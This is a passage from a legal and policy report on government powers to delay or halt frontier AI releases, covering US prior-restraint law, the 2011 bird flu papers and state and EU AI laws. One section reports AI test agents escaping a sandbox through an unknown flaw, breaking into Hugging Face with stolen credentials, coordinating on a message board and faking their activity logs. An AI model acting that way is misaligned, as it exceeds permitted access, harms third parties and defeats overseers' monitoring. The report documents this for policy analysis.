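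A developer's warning would rarely meet those tests. OpenAI's first statement on Astra, that it could not rule out a Critical capability, is close to what Brennan meant by conjecture. Its later confirmation was firmer, but someone would still have had to get past the safeguards and attack a real system, so the damage would not be direct or certain. Officials could more easily show that the damage was irreparable if the developer planned to release the weights, since nobody can recall them.

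The government's best argument comes from Justice Byron White's concurrence in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Pentagon Papers case. White was sure that publication would do substantial damage, but he rejected the restraint "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Congress had passed no law allowing it. If Congress passed a narrow law authorizing stop orders for dangerous models, officials could argue that the case no longer controlled the outcome.

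The government had a law to rely on in 1979, when a magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act restricted such information and allowed the government to seek court orders. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order blocking publication on 9 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979) and replaced it with a longer one on 28 March. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, because its technical details might help a country build the bomb sooner. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed much the same information. The magazine published the article that November, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009).

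No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so it is a weak precedent, but its facts suggest when a judge might accept a restraint on weights. If testers had shown that a model could reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Congress had passed a law about such models, the government's case would resemble the one Warren heard. The case would be weaker against a model that finds software flaws, because defenders need the same ability and can often repair the damage.

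The precedent would not justify shutting down a hosted model over one dangerous subject, because the provider can block that subject and leave the rest available. It also does not apply to private testing, where nothing is about to be published. Mark and Scher expect a system for classifying AI research to face the full prior-restraint test, because it would stop researchers from publishing their findings.

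Timing also matters in practice, because a judge is unlikely to forbid the release of weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Justice William Douglas noted that many copies of the Pentagon Papers were already in circulation, and *The Progressive*'s secret got out through a newspaper.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

Courts are more tolerant of a system that reviews material before release if it limits the reviewers' power. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because an exhibitor could wait a long time for a decision and was not assured a quick ruling from a judge. The Court required three safeguards, which Congress could adapt to frontier models.

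| Safeguard | What the film censors had to do | What an AI law could require |
|---|---|---|
| Short deadline | Approve the film or go to court within a brief, fixed period | The order expires after 14 days unless officials file a case |
| Prompt court review | Keep things as they were only until a judge could rule quickly | A judge decides within 60 days; existing partners keep their access |
| Burden on the government | Prove that the film was not protected | Officials prove the danger, and the developer need not prove safety |

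The 14-day and 60-day limits come from *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), in which the Court read them into a law on importing obscene material. They are long for an industry that replaces its leading models within months, and Congress could set shorter ones.

The Ninth Circuit applied the same safeguards to the encryption rules in Bernstein's case, and found that officials had no firm deadline and that applicants could not get meaningful court review. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark and sets no deadline for a decision, so it would have similar weaknesses if the government ever made the order's review compulsory.

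Two recent proposals build such protections into AI licensing. Mark and Scher suggest that an agency approve models before training, release of weights or access over the internet. They would add clear published standards to the three safeguards in *Freedman*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Including them is sensible because the law could then survive whichever way the courts decide, though the government would lose some time and freedom of action.

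The burden of proof is the difficult part. In most safety licensing the applicant has to prove that the product is safe, as a drug company does, and Mark and Scher want AI developers to do the same. Under *Freedman*, however, the government bears the burden. Officials could rely on *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need the *Freedman* safeguards because it was unrelated to what people said there. The developer can be required to carry the burden if judges see a model test as a safety inspection, but probably not if they see it as a review of what the model will say.

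Brennan raised another difficulty in the Pentagon Papers case, writing that *Freedman* was "not in point" because it concerned obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect. A quick hearing cannot justify suppressing protected speech. The government would answer that instructions for an attack are closer to speech that forms part of a crime, which is also unprotected. That argument fits dangerous replies better than a whole model, most of whose replies are harmless.

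Published standards also take time to write. Mark and Scher estimate that an important regulation can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public consultation and up to 90 more days in a second review. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time officials need to draft the regulation and answer comments. This timetable shows why they want Congress to exempt an AI agency from much of the process. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, their publisher describes the paper as a starting point.

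### When a request becomes coercion

Officials can avoid many of these problems by asking instead of ordering, but a request can also violate the First Amendment. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people. It thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the listed books, and the distributor stopped selling them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it had only given advice. The Court called this a system of informal censorship, partly because distributors had no hearing and no prompt way to get a judge's decision.

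In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's chief insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by an insurer if it stopped doing business with the group. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not make threats that a reasonable person would understand as punishment for speech. Judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened and whether the official mentioned consequences.

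These factors are mixed for the request over GPT-5.6, which Semafor covered in *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Officials had power over OpenAI and had just used export controls against Anthropic, but no public evidence shows that anyone threatened OpenAI.

A challenge to a similar request would be stronger today because BIS has since warned that it could restrict models that bypass the voluntary review. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the review as "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that the promise of no mandatory licensing "means nothing" if officials can severely restrict an unapproved model after release.

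The government could reply that *Vullo* forbids threats meant to suppress speech, and that it was trying to prevent cyberattacks. This works if a model is not speech, or if officials can point to a specific danger. It would not work if they appeared to be punishing a company for its opinions, as Judge Rita Lin found when she blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. Her March order called them "classic First Amendment retaliation" (Reason, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in that case, calls the administration's wider approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst (Noble and McSherry, *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, 2026).

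Few people are in a position to sue over a request. The developer may prefer a quick release to a lawsuit, and its customers would struggle to prove that officials caused the delay. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lacked standing because they could not show that official pressure had caused it. A request would be safest if officials gave their reasons, stated in writing that the company could refuse, and did not mention export licences or federal contracts.

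### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's property "without due process of law", which usually means notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much process an order needs, courts weigh the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure.

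To claim a right to a hearing, a developer must first have an entitlement that the order would take away. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when the university did not renew it, because he had no entitlement to a second year. A company that already sells a model lawfully has a better claim than one that is still waiting to release it. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to state when a developer's entitlement begins, and to make licences expire so that the entitlement does not last indefinitely.

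In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing later. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's health inspectors to seize 47 barrels of poultry they believed had gone bad, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same reasoning would support an order issued without a prior hearing against a model that attackers were already using. The poultry's owner could recover its value if the inspectors were wrong, but a developer might never win back customers who had moved to a rival.

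The government must explain its decision even when it relies on secret evidence. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a naval training site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have received the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before losing its property. By that standard the June order against Anthropic looked vulnerable, although the talks that followed gave the company a chance to respond. A short emergency order would probably survive if officials provided an unclassified summary at once and a hearing within days.

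A company could also complain that officials singled it out. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of one homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. The Court said she could sue for irrational treatment. Anthropic's claim that rival models could find the same flaws resembles hers, but the government would win if it could show any reasonable basis for the difference in treatment. Mark and Scher think such a challenge is very unlikely to succeed, and advise officials to document why they treat one developer differently.

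### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized a model's weights for military use, the developer would have a strong claim. A stop order leaves the weights with the developer, so a court would weigh the financial loss, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Developers would often lose. The Supreme Court remarked in 1992 that owners of commercial goods should know that a new rule might make their property worthless. Ten years later it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation, which suggests that a delay of a few weeks would rarely require it.

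Trade secrets get more protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing a pesticide maker's data after promising to keep it confidential. The government may therefore have to compensate a developer if it collects the developer's test results in confidence and then passes them to competitors.

Compensation is also a poor substitute for legal authority. In *Youngstown* the government argued that the steel companies did not need an injunction because they could claim damages later. The Supreme Court doubted that owners could recover for an unlawful seizure, and thought that losses from the government running their businesses might be impossible to measure. A developer that lost the first month of sales for a new model would face the same difficulty, so its lawyers would probably ask a judge to suspend the order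 before seeking damages.

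## The 2011 bird flu papers: a government asks for delay

In 2011 two research groups altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as people do. The US government had funded both studies and learned of the results before any journal published them. It asked the researchers and two journals to leave out the details, but did not try to forbid publication, which would have been a prior restraint. Just over three months later, the government's advisers decided that the work could appear after all. Several writers have since used the episode as a precedent for AI.

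### The request

About 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, but the virus rarely infected humans and hardly ever spread between them. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether it could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

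That autumn the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. According to Imperiale (2012), a virologist who served on the board, it had 22 members and had drawn up criteria for such reviews in 2007. It had ruled on only one earlier case, the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, and had quickly supported publication (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, *Restricted Science*, 2014).

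This time the board unanimously recommended that the papers report the general result without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. On 20 December 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services passed the advice to the authors and editors. The official statement, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), calls the recommendations "non-binding". Board members later wrote in *Science* that they had found the risk of public harm unusually high. Their chair, Paul Keim, said "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous", according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*.

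Some officials in the same department defended the research. Ten days after the request, Anthony Fauci, Gary Nabel and Francis Collins of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had paid for the studies, published "A flu virus risk worth taking" in the *Washington Post*. Wain-Hobson, who opposes such experiments, criticises the article in *Chilled Virology*.

CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) reported that the journals responded cautiously but suggested they might comply. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said that flu researchers needed the full details and that the journal was discussing how to give them access, according to Canadian Poultry's *The U.S. Asks Journals Not to Publish Avian Influenza Studies*. The government had promised to build a secure system for providing that access. Both research teams reluctantly agreed to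 withhold the details, according to a news report excerpted by SEJ (2011), and the journals held the papers back.

### The pause and the reversal

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with the viruses they had already made. About 40 researchers took part, and the pause ended up lasting a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said they would observe it too.

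The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and the shortened papers under tight security and concluded that removing details was "not viable". The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The promised system for sending the details to laboratories in many countries while keeping them secret did not exist, and no one could build it quickly. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public. Some members had a stake in publishing, but the group's practical objections did not depend on that.

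The American board met again on 29 and 30 March in Bethesda, Maryland. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that officials handed Imperiale the drafts in person because a foreign government had judged one of them too risky to post or email. Members received a classified briefing and questioned the authors, who had revised their papers. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012).

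The split over Fouchier's paper was partly about how dangerous his altered viruses were. The majority thought they did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they appeared as dangerous as the strain he had started from, which often kills people. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, while the minority thought that natural viruses might evolve differently and that surveillance was too weak for the findings to be useful soon.

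One board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, criticised the process in a letter to NIH on 12 April, Richards reported in *Flu Review Criticized*. Eight days later Collins, the director of NIH, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Advice, money and a Dutch licence

The board's advice had no legal force, and either journal could have printed its paper in full on 21 December without breaking American law. The delay of four to six months happened because editors and scientists chose to wait, so officials never had to show what they would do if someone refused.

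Officials did have some hold over the researchers through funding. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that NIH's contract terms required the Rotterdam laboratory to follow NIH policies and relevant US regulations. But Erasmus had been considering this research since 1997, so losing NIH's money might not have ended its interest. Ending a grant also cannot undo a finished paper. Officials made no public threat to end the funding.

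On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the government published a policy allowing agencies to ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research, or refuse or end its funding if other safeguards were inadequate. In a footnote, the government warned that restricting publication might raise export-control issues. American export rules generally exempt published research, so details that a journal leaves out may need a licence before an American scientist shares them with a foreign colleague.

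The only binding demand came from the Netherlands. Dutch officials told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. They saw the licence "as the only instrument available", according to slides on the debate published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the requirement covered applied research but not fundamental research. Scientists called this censorship. Fouchier at first refused to apply, then applied under protest because he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. The government granted the licence in late April 2012, so the requirement added little to the delay.

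Erasmus then went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that, under the ruling, similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, holding that the lower court should not have decided the case because the government had already granted the licence. The suit over the June 2026 controls on Anthropic ended similarly, when the customer who sued dropped the case once the models were available again. In both cases officials stretched export law to cover a new kind of release, and lifting the restriction left the legal question open.

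### From a request to a funding ban

The American rules grew stricter over the next 14 years, but they continued to work through federal money.

| Date | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning research that people could directly misuse to cause serious harm | Told agencies to review work they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins |
| 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped new federal money for "gain-of-function" studies, which give a pathogen new abilities, on flu and certain coronaviruses |
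| 2017 | End of the pause | Sent the riskiest proposals to a health department committee before funding |
| May 2024 | Broader oversight policy | Would have taken effect in May 2025 |
| July 2026 | Current policy | Bans federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" |

The 2014 pause followed accidents in government laboratories. Dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to anthrax, someone found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured NIH storage room, and the CDC shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake. A group that included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch organised a call for rigorous studies of risks and benefits, which hundreds of scientists signed. Hundreds of others signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

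The pause also stopped work that officials later judged to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, had to suspend all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. The committee that replaced the pause could be very slow. In February 2022, one team asked NIH to fund a study of mutations that already existed in the COVID-19 virus. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

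On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement came out nearly 15 months after the order, on 28 July 2026, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

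*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) sends borderline projects to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. A federally funded scientist whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

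The policy largely exempts privately funded research. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to a footnote, stopping all such work would require a new statute. The policy also does not restrict most purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. A White House group will monitor AI in biology, but the policy does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) pointed out.

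### What the delay achieved and cost

The delay did not keep the details secret, so its value depends on how people used the time. The researchers used it to explain their work better. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reports that Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, and said more about the public health benefits. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the board changed its mind because it came to understand those benefits. Officials also finished their first policy for reviewing such research, and they might have had less reason to hurry without the request.

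The main drawback of the delay was that health agencies waited months for information the WHO group considered urgent. The request also strained relations with countries that supply virus samples. Board members feared that foreign governments would think the United States was hiding useful health information and might be less willing to cooperate.

How much the wait mattered depends on how useful the findings were, and experts still disagree about that. NIH says the studies helped scientists recognise which changes in the virus are most threatening. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, told Undark that researchers now check new H5N1 strains for such changes and prioritise the worrying strains for vaccine development. Lipsitch doubts that laboratory results predict what happens in nature, and says the work produced nothing new for countermeasures. Ralph Baric, a virologist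 who sees value in the studies, says they also published a template for making flu spread better between ferrets. If Sutton is right, the delay held up useful warnings. If Lipsitch is right, the delay did little harm to public health, but the board gave up its original caution for very little benefit.

Delaying publication for a few months was reasonable because it allowed a second look at a decision nobody could reverse. Imperiale, who voted to publish, remembered sitting exhausted in an airport afterwards and wondering, "what if something bad does happen?" Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper, though that does not show that publishing was safe. The delay also did little to settle how to oversee such research. Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who had served on the board, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus.

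### How far the comparison with AI goes

A 2020 paper by AI researchers, *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin), compares Fouchier's case with that of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019 for fear that people would use it for propaganda. OpenAI found little misuse and then published the largest version. The paper praises this effort but notes that it was voluntary and that not every organisation could afford it. It also says that export controls did not govern algorithms, a claim that has been less certain since the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

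In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose treating research on powerful language models as dual-use research of concern. They adapt the board's seven categories of risky experiment. For example, a virus's ability to evade detection becomes a model's ability to behave undetectably. They see political value in the label even if it brings no new powers, but concede that the biological rules depend on government funding and that such levers are "not in place for LLMs".

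The comparison is closest for an open-weight model, which, like a published paper, can't be recalled after release. Officials can still act after a hosted model is released, as long as someone has the power to withdraw it. Hosting also makes selective access much easier. The board wanted a way to share dangerous findings only with people who needed them, and in March 2012 it was still urging the government to build one. Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to its partners in April 2026 because they used the model without receiving the weights. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) notes that leading companies increasingly restrict their most capable models in this way.

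Skilled people may get around the safeguards on a hosted model, just as they may work out the methods left out of a paper. But a scientist works out a missing method in private, and the journal cannot take back the clues it published. A developer can monitor attempts to get around its safeguards and repair a weakness, as Anthropic did with Fable.

Officials have much less financial influence over AI developers than over university laboratories. A laboratory that loses federal grants for five years may have to close, whereas Anthropic could afford to give up its Pentagon contract. Waiting also costs AI developers more. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost no sales while the board deliberated, but an AI developer may lose customers to a rival within weeks. Rivals are a concern in virology too. Baric warns that strict American rules could push research to countries with weaker ones, and Anthropic makes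 a similar argument against pausing alone.

The board's main advantage was its procedure. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) observed that biotechnology already had institutions for deciding when to restrict release, and asked what similar institutions for AI might look like. In 2012 the board considered classified evidence and still published its votes, its reasons and the minority's objections. In June 2026 the Commerce Department published no assessment to support its order against Anthropic's models. The bird flu case suggests that officials can protect secrets and still give the public a substantive explanation.

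An AI board would have a harder job than the biosecurity board, whose members could read two finished papers in two days and still disagreed about what one of them showed. Testers have to draw out a model's abilities, may miss some, and may have to start again when a new version arrives. An AI board would also need more independence from officials with a stake in the decision. Collins and Fauci, whose agency had funded the studies, argued for publication at the March meeting. Officials who judge an AI model may similarly work for a government that wants to buy it.

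The board reviewed the papers only after the viruses existed. It could influence what was published, but the viruses stayed in the laboratories, and it said that agencies should deal with such risks earlier in the research. The same problem arises when a developer's staff use a dangerous model for weeks before its release. The 2026 policy now requires federally funded biologists who make a dangerous discovery to stop work and report it within a day, but no federal rule requires an AI developer to stop when its own tests reveal a dangerous capability.

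## Laws that attach powers to notice: US states, the European Union, Britain and China

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents, but California passed such a law in 2025. New York and Illinois followed, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California and New York can fine a developer that fails to report an incident, but unlike the European Union, they cannot order it to delay a model. Britain tests models without a statutory basis, and China requires companies to file with a regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public.

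### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that includes their danger thresholds, and a report on each new model. Every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #63*). These summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to an early warning, because they can cover models the public has not seen.

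Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm;
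- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind of incident can happen before anyone is hurt. A late amendment limited some of the others to cases that "actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature bill analysis. OpenAI's warning of 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical did not count as an incident because it was based on a test result that had harmed nobody.

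State officials can do little with a report except pass it on. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), they may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and it is exempt from the public records law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny, another law firm. That is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million.

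The penalty also applies to a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. A company that voluntarily promised to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready, and then released it anyway, would be breaking state law. But the state could only fine the company after the release, and the company could avoid the fine by rewriting its framework before the release, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

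Supporters see the law as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. It calls the law a critical first step and says California will need to ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, as the state had already learned in July.

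### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that they found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. OpenAI said the models reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR, which investigated later, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

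About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had been hurt, so the only reporting category that might have applied was deception. That category has an exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception. METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a stricter official could have argued that the incident qualified, but would still have had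 to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The state therefore depended on what OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to publish. The outside inquiry also depended on OpenAI. Its investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

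State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch for shutting a model down in an emergency. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Auditors might have noticed the weak sandbox. A kill switch would probably have helped less, because OpenAI says it did not know its agents had escaped until Hugging Face told it.

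OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked for advice on four changes: outside verifiers stationed in the laboratories, independent checks of safety frameworks, a kill switch, and a wider definition of incidents that covers loss of control. The recommendations, published on 18 November, went further and would let the state order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Until the legislature acts, California has no such power, and Congress could override any law the state passes.

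### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed its final version on 27 March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

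The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amended law drops the ban and follows California's approach. The ban would have given the attorney general a legal basis to oppose a particular release, although a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable.

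New York created a specialised regulator, a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The department could use that authority to demand more detailed reports, but it would have trouble justifying a rule that let it halt a release, because the final statute is about disclosure. New York officials will hear about an incident up to 12 days sooner than California officials, but will be no better able to stop the model.

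### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws in its caption, but not SB 53.

The law against unfair competition covers deceptive business practices. Under it, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. The law of public nuisance lets officials act against something that endangers a whole community. The complaint argues that OpenAI's testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

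According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI later admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In one case, according to the complaint, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. The state still has to prove these allegations, though the figure of 80 is harder to dispute if it came from OpenAI.

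Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

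The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's complaint says the company answered his subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstructing the state's investigation. Pennsylvania's attorney general has joined a coalition of attorneys general demanding transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

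A judge can order a company to change how it tests models before release, a power that SB 53 gives no official. The state might get such an order before a full trial. When a public body sues under a statute that expressly allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

Public nuisance cases can also be very slow. Several California counties and cities sued paint manufacturers in 2000 for promoting lead paint that they knew was dangerous. An appeals court largely upheld a judgment against the companies in 2017, and they settled in 2019 for $305 million. OpenAI could argue that the break-in harmed one company, not a community, and that OpenAI has already fixed the problem. The second argument may be stronger against an injunction, which is meant to prevent future harm.

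A lawsuit is harder to use before harm has occurred. Courts can forbid a nuisance that has not yet begun, but they want strong evidence that the harm is coming, and a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a dangerous capability would not be enough. Bonta's earlier agreement with OpenAI over its 2025 restructuring as a for-profit company does not solve this problem, because it leaves the power to halt a release with a safety committee of the company's nonprofit parent.

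On 22 November Bonta explained the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling had been reported by then.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing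 needs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends.

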